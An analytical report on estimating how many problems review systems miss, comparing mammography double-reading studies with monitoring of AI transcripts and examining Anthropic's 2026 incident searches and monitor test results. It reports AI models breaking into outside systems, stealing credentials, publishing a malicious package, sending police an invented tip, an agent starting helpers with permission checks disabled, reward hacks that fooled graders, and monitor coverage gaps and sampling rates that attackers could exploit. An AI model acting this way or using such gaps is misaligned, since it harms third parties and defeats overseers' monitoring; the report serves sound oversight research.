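Changing the question reviewers are asked may be a cheaper way to reduce misses. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments with about 40 adults each. The researchers asked people to pick out the item most similar to a target in every display, whether or not it contained one, and this greatly reduced the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Staff reviewing transcripts could similarly name the most suspicious step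 in each one before deciding whether it breaks a rule. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to inattention, which this approach could also reduce. The experiments used pictures, so it is unclear whether the strategy would work on long texts.

### When reviewers can see an earlier verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a program's verdict without checking it properly. A reviewer with this bias may overlook a defect because the program didn't flag it, or uphold a flag that is wrong. Reviewers can defer to colleagues in a similar way. English breast screening allows this to be studied on a very large scale, because some centres let the second reader see the first reader's decision and others hide it.

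*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1,119,191 women from 43 centres to estimate how often the second reader would recall a woman attending her first screening.

| First reader's decision | Second reader recalls, decision hidden | Second reader recalls, decision visible |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| No recall | 2.33% | 2.32% |

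A visible flag made the second reader more likely to agree, and a visible all-clear made no difference. This is mildly reassuring for reviews in which staff know that a monitor has passed a transcript. But first readers clear about 95% of women, so the second reader learns very little from an all-clear, and staff might take a trusted program's verdict more seriously.

The effect on cancer detection is less clear. Cooper and colleagues found no definite difference in how many cancers the centres detected, but the study was not randomised, so other differences between the centres may have influenced the results. They also cite a Dutch programme without arbitration that found 83% of cancers when it hid the first verdict and 76% when it didn't. Hiding the earlier verdict takes little effort, so it is probably the better default when the second reading is meant to find what the first missed.

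People can also trust a program too little. In the study by Warren and colleagues, arbitrators overruled some of the AI tool's correct flags.

### An automated stage that helped

MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, is the clearest case of an automated stage improving human review. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading of their mammograms or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The program also helped the radiologists locate suspicious areas.

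*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection figures in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports a 44% reduction in reading workload.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
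| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main purpose was to check that AI support didn't raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and AI support passed this test. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial hasn't shown that AI support reduces interval cancers. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

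Sensitivity rose mainly because screening found more cancers. For every 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years. Many of them were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of real benefit. A developer could see the same pattern if a new monitor logged far more defects but the number of incidents after release hardly changed. The developer would then need to know whether the extra defects were early signs of serious problems or would never have caused harm.

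MASAI's design limited the damage automation bias could do. The program couldn't clear a mammogram by itself, because a radiologist read even those with the lowest score. A low score removed only the second reading, and mammograms with the highest score still had two. This differs from a confirmation chain, where nobody reads what the filter passes. The trial tested the program's scores together with its help in locating cancers, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

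The program may also have helped because it and human readers miss different cancers. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI system set to match the first reader's false-alarm rate found 68.3% of cancers, and the reader found 68.6%. But the system gave its highest score to 122 (40%) of the 305 cancers that screening had not caught (interval cancers). It also gave that score to about 9% of women without cancer, so acting on every highest score would produce many false alarms.

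The gain may not fully carry over to a new site. In old records from the English study with 39 months of follow-up, Google's AI system found more cancers than the first readers did. When the researchers ran it at 12 working sites, its scores had shifted, and the researchers had to reset the threshold. A monitor tuned on one model's transcripts could also need a new threshold for the next model.

### Whether a safety net makes readers careless

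A reviewer who knows that someone else will read the same item might make less effort, which psychologists call social loafing. Double reading doesn't measure this directly, because every reader in these programmes knows there is another. Coolen and colleagues say they can't be sure that radiologists would read the same way without a second reader to catch what they miss.

In the mammography study, the pair of readers missed 168 cancers and the first reader alone missed 250. For the second reader to add nothing, a radiologist who knew there was no second reader would have to miss a third fewer cancers than first readers do now. That seems a lot for experienced staff who each read at least 10,000 mammograms a year. An effect that large is less implausible for a tired employee on the fourth layer of a release review who assumes that the other three have worked.

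The pairs in Wolfe's experiments searched together and did no better at finding rare targets. Loafing could explain this, but two people looking at the same screen can also influence each other, as Cooper and colleagues' readers did. A developer that pays for a second reading should at least keep the readers separate and record each verdict before they talk. It could also measure loafing directly by telling reviewers that theirs is the only check on a random set of seeded transcripts, then comparing their miss rate on that set with the usual rate.

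### From mammograms to transcripts

None of these studies measured people reading AI transcripts, so their miss rates shouldn't serve as estimates for that work. Radiologists look for one disease in a standard set of images and usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Staff at an AI company may read a session that lasted hours, and the problem might be a single command or a pattern visible only across many steps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, separates perceptual tasks such as reading scans from open-ended reasoning about unstructured information. Its strongest evidence that AI helps comes from perceptual tasks, while reading a transcript is mostly open-ended reasoning.

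In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a systematic review, volunteers screened 10,198 records after a training module with only five practice records. They missed 14 of the 123 eligible studies, or 11%. The researchers blamed the narrow training and the complexity of the studies. Staff or contractors checking a model for new kinds of behaviour are in a similar position, because they may have few past examples to practise on.

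The prevalence effect is more likely to carry over, at least in direction, since it has appeared both in students looking for tools and in specialists looking for cancer. Its effect on a stage depends on the stage's position in the review. In the earlier example of a single monitor, about one in seven flagged transcripts would contain a real defect, compared with about one in 940 of those the monitor examined and did not flag, which is rarer than cancer in a screening clinic. Staff auditing the unflagged transcripts would probably miss a larger share of the defects than staff reading the flagged ones, so the audit is likely to underestimate how much the monitor missed.

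Tests of the reviewers have a similar problem. If half the transcripts in a test contain a defect, the staff's score will probably overstate how well they do in real reviews, as the laboratory session did for Evans and colleagues' radiologists. If better training makes a model misbehave less often, reviewers may also miss a larger share of the misbehaviour that remains.

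## Estimating misses that no stage recorded

A developer has to estimate how many transcript defects every check missed, because those defects may never be found, whereas a cancer that mammogram readers miss is usually found later. The developer can plant known defects, read a random sample of what nobody flagged, or compare what two separate reviews found. Anthropic's 2026 searches of its own transcripts show how hard it is to get a trustworthy estimate when the defects are severe and very rare.

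### Planting known defects

Suppose a developer plants S defects among its transcripts and the review flags s of them. The estimated recall is s/S. If the review also confirmed x real defects, then

estimated misses = x(S − s)/s.

A review that flags 80 of 100 planted defects and confirms 200 real ones has probably missed about 50 real defects. Accounting only for chance, the 95% confidence interval for recall is 71% to 87%, which puts the number missed between about 29 and 82.

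The larger uncertainty is whether the planted defects are as hard to find as the real ones. If the review finds 80% of the planted defects but only 40% of the real ones, the 200 confirmed defects are out of 500, and the review has missed 300. The developer would see the same results if the review had found 80% of both. Planted defects are probably easier to find as a rule, because staff tend to model them on past incidents that engineers have usually used to tune the monitors.

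To measure the whole review, the developer must plant defects before the first filter and follow each one until somebody upholds or dismisses it. Planting them in the queue that staff read tests only the staff. The defects must also arrive by the ordinary route. If an engineer copies 100 planted transcripts straight into the folder that the monitor reads, the test can't reveal that the monitor never receives the contents of another folder.

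A perfect score on a few planted defects is weak evidence that a review has high recall. If its results on different defects are independent, a review with recall r finds all S planted defects with probability r^S. The lowest recall that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is therefore 0.05^(1/S).

| Planted defects, all found | Lowest recall compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
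|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

### Sampling what nobody flagged

In a lawsuit, one side may have to search millions of emails and files for relevant documents, and software often does the first sort. To check the software, lawyers read a random sample of the documents it rejected. They call this an elusion test, and the elusion rate is the share of rejected documents that are relevant. A developer can do the same by having staff read a random sample of n of the N unflagged transcripts. If they find d defects, the estimated number of misses is N × d/n.

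Often d is zero. The estimate is then zero too, but a small sample could easily contain no defects by luck. The rule of three gives an upper limit:

1. Let p be the share of unflagged transcripts that contain a defect. The chance that n random transcripts contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. Find the largest p at which this would still happen 5% of the time, by setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
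4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If staff read 3,000 of a million unflagged transcripts and find no defects, the defect rate among unflagged transcripts could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which would mean about 1,000 misses. If the review had confirmed 200 defects, its recall could be as low as 200/1,200, or 17%.

Reading this sample of 3,000 transcripts takes 300 hours at six minutes each, the earlier assumption for staff reading. To show that recall is at least 90%, the developer would have to rule out more than about 22 misses in the million transcripts. That would require a sample of roughly 130,000 transcripts with no defects, which would take 13,000 hours to read. If the sample of 3,000 contained one defect, the estimate would be about 330 misses, and the upper limit would rise to nearly 1,600.

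A low elusion rate can make a poor review look good. The earlier monitor, with 90% recall, missed 8 defects among the 7,532 transcripts it read but didn't flag, an elusion rate of about 0.1%. The review in the present example has the same elusion rate but a recall of 17%. The rates match because almost all the unflagged transcripts in both cases are sound. If a developer announces that 99.9% of its unflagged transcripts are clean, readers also need the number of defects it found to work out the recall.

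The rule of three assumes that staff recognise every defect they read, which the prevalence effect makes unlikely. If they miss 30%, the share of cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic in Evans and colleagues' study, the upper limit on misses rises from 1,000 to about 1,430, and recall could be as low as 12%.

The rule also assumes that the transcripts are independent. Suppose the 3,000 come from 30 training runs, 100 from each, and a faulty setting puts a defect in every transcript of an affected run. The staff have effectively sampled 30 runs, so up to about 10% of all runs could be faulty.

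Staff can make better use of their time by sampling more heavily where they expect defects, then weighting the results from each group by its size. Say 20,000 of the million transcripts scored just below the monitor's threshold. If staff read 1,500 of these and find 15 defects, they can estimate 200 misses in that group, from which a simple random sample would have included few transcripts. But if they read only 1,500 of the other 980,000 and find no defects, that group could still contain 1,960, nearly twice the limit from the simple sample. A developer worried about a model that hides its behaviour well would therefore be wrong to read too few of the low-scoring transcripts.

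### Comparing the finds of two reviews

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. If a quarter of the marked fish turn up in the new catch, that catch probably took about a quarter of all the fish. The method is called capture-recapture, and it also works on defects. If two reviews find n₁ and n₂ defects, and m of these are the same, then m/n₁ estimates the recall of the second review, and

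estimated total = n₁n₂/m.

If one review finds 60 problems, the other finds 50, and 30 of these are the same, the estimated total is 100. The two reviews together found 80, so they probably missed 20. This method is attractive because nobody has to plant problems or read many clean transcripts.

The formula requires the two reviews to be independent, but much of the evidence on paired checks casts doubt on this. Applying the formula to three pairs from earlier sections, where the true totals are known or assumed, shows roughly how far off it can be.

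| Pair | Found by each | Found by both | Estimated misses | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar monitors (invented) | 800 and 800 | 730 | 7 | 130 |
| Monitor and staff with different criteria (invented) | 750 and 410 | 267 | 259 | 107 |
| Two Danish mammogram readers | 379 and 356 | 301 | 14 | 144 |

The similar monitors both find nearly all the easy defects, and this large overlap makes the formula underestimate how many defects they missed. The monitor and the staff tend to find different kinds of defect, so the formula overestimates their misses, which is at least the more cautious error. If we exclude the cancers that probably weren't visible in the Danish case, the readers missed 24, and the estimate of 14 is reasonable. Capture-recapture can't count defects that neither review had any chance of finding.

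Estimating easy and hard defects separately can correct the estimate for the similar monitors. Each monitor found 760 easy defects, 722 of which both found, giving an estimate of 800 easy defects in total. Each found 40 hard defects, 8 of which both found, giving an estimate of 200. Together these give the correct total of 1,000. But the developer would need a way to tell hard defects from easy ones that didn't depend on the monitors' results, and the estimate for hard defects relies on only eight defects that both monitors found.

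The method doesn't work in a confirmation chain, because the second stage finds only defects that the first stage already found. Then m equals n₂, and the formula gives n₁ as the total regardless of how many defects the first stage missed.

### Anthropic's four incidents

In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether its Claude models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic had found three incidents by the next day and published them on 30 July. A fourth was found afterwards.

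All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a fictional target to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside company that builds cybersecurity evaluations, supplied the exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

| Model | Runs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task |
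| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software; 15 outside systems ran it, and the model used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

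Anthropic's routine checks had caught none of this. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample can easily miss a handful of bad runs. A random sample of one transcript in ten has about a 52% chance of including at least one of these seven runs, and a sample of one in a hundred has about a 7% chance. The review must also detect the problem in any bad run it covers.

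Anthropic also could not rely on the victims to report the intrusions. When it disclosed the three incidents, it had reached two of the three companies, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### A miss that better reading would not have prevented

In August, while assembling transcripts to share with the evaluation organisation METR, Anthropic found a set with internet access that its July search had left out. The set contained the Opus 4.6 incident from January. In its alignment assessment of 9 September, Anthropic explains that the July search used an AI agent to look for relevant transcripts because there were so many and the company wanted to disclose incidents quickly.

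This was a coverage miss. The July search never examined the January run for an intrusion, so a more perceptive reader wouldn't have helped. A detection miss would be an intrusion in one of the 141,006 runs that the search examined and passed as harmless. Better instructions or a second reading can reduce detection misses. Preventing coverage misses requires a complete list of what there is to search, compiled from a source other than the search, such as the company's records of every evaluation it has run.

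The methods described above would have given no warning of it if Anthropic had applied them only to the 141,006 runs. The review could have caught every incident planted among those runs, and a random sample of the unflagged runs could have contained no missed incidents.

The distinction depends on the step being considered. The agent's job was to recognise transcripts with internet access, and it failed to do so for the January set, so for that step alone this was a detection miss. Overall recall is the same whichever factor includes the loss, but the distinction matters a great deal if a developer publishes the recall of its readers and leaves out the step that chose what they read.

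In a letter of 10 August, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) and 21 other members of Congress asked Anthropic on what basis it could give an assurance that "no comparable incident remains undiscovered". Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter, dated 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. The questions he considered not fully answered included what period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident a week later.

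Casar was right to ask about coverage. The figure of 141,006 runs doesn't show how complete the review was without the total number of runs that could have been reviewed. The earliest incidents known in August dated from April, and a list of the months and evaluations covered would have given outsiders a chance to notice a gap in January.

### What re-finding four incidents can prove

After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included reinforcement learning environments, logs of subagents (helpers that a model gives part of its task to), many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search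 found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Widening the search was the right response to a coverage miss. But the wider scan was also a confirmation chain, and Claude never reviewed the 472 million transcripts that the initial scan set aside. An intrusion that left no recognisable address in the record would have been missed at that step. Claude could also have dismissed a real intrusion because the transcript made it look simulated. One of Anthropic's monitors made this mistake when the company later tested the monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript.

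The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* credits the scan with finding the incidents. Anthropic says only that the scan found them again, so they were already known and serve as test cases, like planted defects. The scan found all four, so by the earlier table its recall could be as low as 47%. At that recall, it would miss any one further incident 53% of the time, but would miss all of four further incidents only about 8% of the time. If the tests had been fair, this result would be moderate evidence against a large number of undiscovered incidents.

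However, the people who designed the scan knew what the four incidents looked like and could choose signs and instructions that would pick them up, so the incidents were not blind tests. The incidents also resemble one another. The same company built all four exercises, all involved an open connection that the model had been told didn't exist, and in each the model attacked outside systems while trying to solve the exercise. A scan that detects one of them will probably detect the rest. If they count as a single test, the result supports a recall above only 5%. Counting the seven runs instead would support a recall above 65% if the scan flagged every one, but four of those runs attacked the same company in the same exercise. Even the 5% figure has little support for a different kind of intrusion, such as one during ordinary coding work.

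The rule of three doesn't apply here, so finding no further incident in 481 million transcripts doesn't show that the rate is below 3 in 481 million. The rule accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the reader recognises every defect. Anthropic scanned the whole collection, so there is no sampling error, and the unknown is how many incidents the scan failed to recognise.

A random sample of the 472 million discarded transcripts wouldn't settle that either. If staff read 3,000 and found nothing, the rest could still contain 472,000 incidents. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of k hidden incidents, the sample must cover a share of 1 − 0.05^(1/k) of the transcripts, which is 53% for four incidents and 26% for ten. Random sampling is suited to faults that occur in one transcript in a thousand, not to incidents this rare.

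Planting takes much less work, since 59 planted incidents are enough to support a recall of 95% if the scan finds them all. Anthropic had suitable transcripts from its study of the incidents, in which it recreated a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise in simulation and ran Mythos 5 on it 150 times. The model took a severely harmful action in 82% of the runs, or about 123 transcripts. If a team had hidden these in the collection without telling the scan's designers, and the scan had found them all, the result would have supported a recall of at least 97% for incidents of this type. An AI had generated the simulated surroundings, so the transcripts might have been easier or harder to spot than real ones. They also would have tested only the type of incident that Anthropic already knew about.

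### Why capture-recapture also gives four

Anthropic knew of four incidents before the wider scan, and the scan found only those four. Capture-recapture therefore estimates a total of 4 × 4/4 = 4, with none missed. Starting from the July search alone, which found three, gives the same total, 3 × 4/3 = 4. So does the usual correction for small numbers, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result.

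The agreement follows from the formula, because whenever a later search finds everything that an earlier one found, m equals n₁ and the estimated total equals the number of cases the later search found. That is a reasonable estimate if the later search was blind, since a search that finds every known case without help probably has high recall. But the designers of Anthropic's scan knew the cases, so its success in finding them is weak evidence of its recall for cases they didn't know. A biologist would make the same mistake if she fished again at the spot where she had just released her marked fish. Nearly every fish she caught would be marked, and she would conclude that there were almost no other fish in the lake.

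To produce a useful estimate, a second team would have to search the complete list of transcripts using its own method, without knowing which transcripts contained the four incidents. METR's investigation only partly meets these conditions. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR could find new incidents, and even one would show that four was too low. But METR is investigating the four known incidents specifically, so finding them again would not help estimate the total.

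### Less severe cases that surfaced later

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases of models misusing live websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to run commands on it, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police say the tip arrived on 18 July and that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, almost three weeks after the company published the results of its wider scan. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic considers these cases substantially less severe than the earlier four.

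They therefore don't contradict the September statement, which was limited to incidents of similar or worse severity. But the police tip could have escaped notice until then in several ways. The wider scan may have left out the transcript or failed to flag it, or Claude may have noticed the tip and judged it too minor to report. Such a difference in criteria would be no reason to doubt the count of severe incidents. A failure of coverage or detection would be more worrying, since the same gap could hide something worse. Anthropic is still reviewing transcripts from web-enabled evaluations, training and internal use, and says it will report further cases as it finds them.

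## Detection rates developers report for their own monitoring

Besides its one-off searches for past incidents, Anthropic routinely runs monitors on its models' training and on its employees' use of them, and it has published test results for several of these monitors. The most detailed results are in its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which covers a model called Claude Mythos Preview. All these figures are self-reported. They can't simply be compared or multiplied together, because one is a share of cheating methods, another a share of single steps and another a share of whole sessions.

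### The review of training tasks

Before training, Anthropic checks its reinforcement learning tasks for loopholes and for prompts that don't match what the grader rewards. This review found many faulty tasks, which staff fixed, but it missed others, and the model trained on them. Anthropic hasn't measured what share of faulty tasks the review catches.

Another check looks for tasks that would reward a model for gaining resources or influence. No task scored highly, and staff who read the highest-scoring ones found nothing worrying. This could mean that the tasks contain no such incentives or that the check misses them. Planting a few tasks that do reward power-seeking would help show which. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, adds that the check works only if a task is what it appears to be. A task that nobody can solve honestly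 might reward a model for seizing extra access, even if its instructions look harmless.

In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for loopholes, faults or misconfiguration, which gives some idea of how much the reviews had missed. An automated review was already supposed to check every task before and during training, but staff were producing tasks faster than it could check them, and reviewers had dismissed some of its correct flags as false alarms.

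Calculating a miss rate from the 10% figure would require knowing how many faulty tasks the earlier reviews removed, which Anthropic hasn't said. Suppose 1,000 tasks were in use and 100 were faulty. If the earlier reviews had removed another 100 faulty tasks, they would have missed half of all the faulty tasks, but if they had removed 900, they would have missed a tenth.

### What the training monitor catches

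Another monitor reads transcripts as the model trains. Anthropic tested one key component of it on realistic reward hacks (exploits of loopholes in tasks) and on datasets that earlier research had used to make models broadly misaligned. The component reliably detected all the datasets and about 90% of the hacks. Three days after publishing this result, Anthropic clarified that it had not tested the full monitoring system, which might do better or worse.

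The 90% is the share of hacks detected, not the share of transcripts flagged. A hack counted as detected if the component flagged it often enough that Anthropic would have rated it a severe issue had it appeared in training. For example, if the threshold were flags on 20% of the relevant transcripts, a hack flagged in 60% of them would count as detected even though the component missed it in the other 40%. This sensibly measures whether engineers would notice a loophole, because a model attempts similar tasks many times and they need to notice only once, but it would greatly overstate the chance of catching a single dangerous action.

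The component failed to detect, or didn't reliably detect, several kinds of hack:

- The model tried to use a tool in an unsupported way, and the monitor called this "wasted / inefficient tool usage".
- The model did only the part of a task that the grader would check, or looked for easy points.
- The model gave a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it.
- The model used a hack that its prompt had described as permissible. Anthropic sometimes includes such permission (an inoculation prompt) so that any cheating is less likely to turn into wider misbehaviour.

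In the unsupported-tool case and the permitted hack, the monitor struggled to classify the behaviour. Clearer criteria might have helped, but better detection wouldn't have. The confident wrong answer is a more worrying miss because it got past both the grader and the monitor, and a model that writes persuasively may fool every AI that reads its answer.

Anthropic doesn't give the number of hacks it tested, but its list implies at least five misses. If those five were 10% of the total, the test included about 50 hacks, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would be roughly 78% to 97%. Even that range assumes the hacks were a random sample of those a new model might invent. Detection also fell when Mythos Preview rewrote the transcripts to look less suspicious, especially when it could try repeatedly.

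Researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and behavioural tests, and didn't notice many important misses. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that didn't depend on the monitor's scores. This is close to an elusion test, but the result is hard to interpret without the counts. At six minutes per transcript, 10 hours of random reading would cover 100 transcripts. Even if none of them contained a miss, up to 3% of the unflagged transcripts could still have a defect.

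### When the grader could read the model's reasoning

Monitors that read a model's reasoning text work best if the model has no incentive to hide anything there. Anthropic therefore tries to keep the reasoning from affecting rewards in training. For Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). According to Anthropic, the affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

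The error was present in 8% of episodes. Training may not have rewarded hidden reasoning in all of them, since some reward code may have ignored the extra text. But in some cases the reasoning was available to an AI model that scores answers by preference, which might have lowered an attempt's score for reasoning that sounded bad. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

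SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without being noticed. The new model did so about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. This suggests a change but doesn't establish its cause, since the new model's much greater capability could explain the whole increase.

If the error did teach models to leave things out of their reasoning, every monitor that relies on that text would share the same weakness. Anthropic later traced such leaks to several misconfigurations and added technical protections when it rebuilt its training system.

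### How much internal use the monitors read

Anthropic's offline monitoring checks records of employees' use of its models after the event. It can alert staff in time to undo damage or prevent a repeat, but it can't block anything. One of its two monitors reads only the completion, Anthropic's term for what the model writes at a single step. The other also reads the prompt, which includes the earlier steps in the session.

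The sampling rates below are from the August Risk Report, as quoted by thezvi and as tabulated in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's guide to the report. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools over many steps.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with reasoning text, from the most common agent scaffolds | Completion | 100% |
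| Other completions with reasoning text and signs of tool use | Completion | 5% |
| Steps where a tool call might have an impact, from common coding scaffolds | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and completion | A further 0.02%, not applied consistently |

The second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags. Filters then remove common false alarms, a summarising tool picks out the most worrying cases, and staff read about 50 a week. The rates are essentially the same as in April, although Anthropic has switched the second monitor from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8.

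A monitor that samples 25% of eligible steps can cover more than 25% of a session, because the prompt for a later step may contain earlier steps. If ten more eligible steps follow a bad one, the chance that the monitor samples at least one of the eleven is 1 − 0.75¹¹, or about 96%. If the bad step comes last, the chance of sampling it is only 25%. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, about half of the text from agent scaffolds reaches the second monitor at some point.

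The table also leaves out AI use that the monitors don't cover. In April, the system didn't cover reinforcement learning, which has its own monitor, or most evaluations. The August report describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the agent started helpers with permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which staff discovered because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

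A much larger gap affected filters meant to stop people from using the models to make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters didn't run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, while about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. The filters therefore caught nothing in those exchanges, whatever their recall on other traffic. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents.

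### Why repetition makes a low sampling rate more useful

A monitor that samples 5% of events and flags 90% of the bad ones it reads has a 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% chance of catching a single bad event. If the same behaviour occurs 50 times and the detections are independent, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.955⁵⁰, or about 90%. The table applies the same calculation to Anthropic's sampling rates, again assuming 90% recall.

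| Share sampled | Chance of catching one event | Chance of catching at least one of 50 | Events needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | Almost 100% | 1 |
| 25% | 22.5% | Almost 100% | About 9 |
| 5% | 4.5% | 90% | About 50 |
| 0.2% | 0.18% | 8.6% | About 1,280 |
| 0.02% | 0.018% | 0.9% | About 12,800 |

A monitor's misses may not be independent. If it misses 10% of events because it never recognises one kind of behaviour, repeating that behaviour won't make it more likely to be caught. The overall chance of catching a behaviour repeated 50 times at 5% sampling is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), or 83%, and no number of repetitions can raise it above 90%.

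According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, part of Anthropic's case for low risk in the August report is that a model that took harmful actions would probably do so many times. Many of the attempts would occur in monitored traffic, the monitors would probably catch at least one, and staff could then limit the damage. This part of the argument covers only harms that staff can reverse.

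The April update argues that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, because even at the rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, a model would more probably attack either never or at least twice. The calculation is correct, since with many independent opportunities that rate gives about a 37% chance of no attack, 37% of exactly one and 26% of two or more. But a reviewer wants to know what happens if the model does attack, and in 58% of those cases it attacks exactly once.

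Even if a model attacked twice, sampling 5% of traffic would give only about a 9% chance of catching at least one attack. Anthropic reasonably adds that a model is unlikely to tune its attack rate so exactly, and ten attempts on traffic sampled at 25% would give a 92% chance of detection. The argument is therefore fairly convincing for repeated behavior in ordinary coding work, but weak for a rare action in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

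All of this assumes that bad behaviour is no more common in the unread traffic than elsewhere. Anthropic thinks the gaps probably lower recall by a fixed amount, because its models didn't name the main weaknesses when asked to guess them. thezvi objects that a developer should never leave any category of output wholly unread, and suggests giving every output at least a small random chance of review. That would make the gaps harder to exploit, but with a chance as small as 0.02%, review would still detect only very frequent behaviour.

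### How the score changes with the test

In Anthropic's April tests, results for the monitor that reads prompts and completions varied widely with the material. The figures are for the version that reasons before giving its verdict.

| Test material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena side tasks, tested model reasons at length | 97% |
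| SHADE-Arena side tasks, tested model doesn't | 94% |
| Secret side tasks completed in a test closer to Anthropic's internal use (69) | 93% |
| MonitorBench Hard, a set of difficult cases (20) | 87% |
| The same cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless activity | 63% |
| The same cases with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 32% |
| Real internal transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour (7) | 71% |
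| Ordinary monitored traffic | 1% |

The reported recall figures range from 32% to 100%. The results from long sessions are the most informative, because the bad behaviour is the same and only the harmless material around it changes. Anthropic points out that the 32% case is less like its real setup, where the monitor runs many times during a session and would often see the behaviour before so much else had followed it. Monitors that read a session only once, at the end, don't get this earlier look.

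The seven real transcripts most closely resemble the cases the monitor is meant to catch, but there are too few to estimate its recall precisely. The monitor caught five of the seven, which is compatible with a recall anywhere from 29% to 96%. An earlier version, which didn't reason first, caught six. None of these tests established a limit on what a determined attacker could do, since a METR tester's best attack strategy got past both versions almost every time.

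The completion-only monitor flagged 96% of SHADE-Arena conversations chosen for their stealth, but only 72% of artificial single completions. In some of the misses, the model considered a harmful action and then decided against it. Anthropic wanted to catch the clearer of these cases, presumably because a model that considers sabotage may later commit it, though a reviewer could reasonably say that nothing had gone wrong in them.

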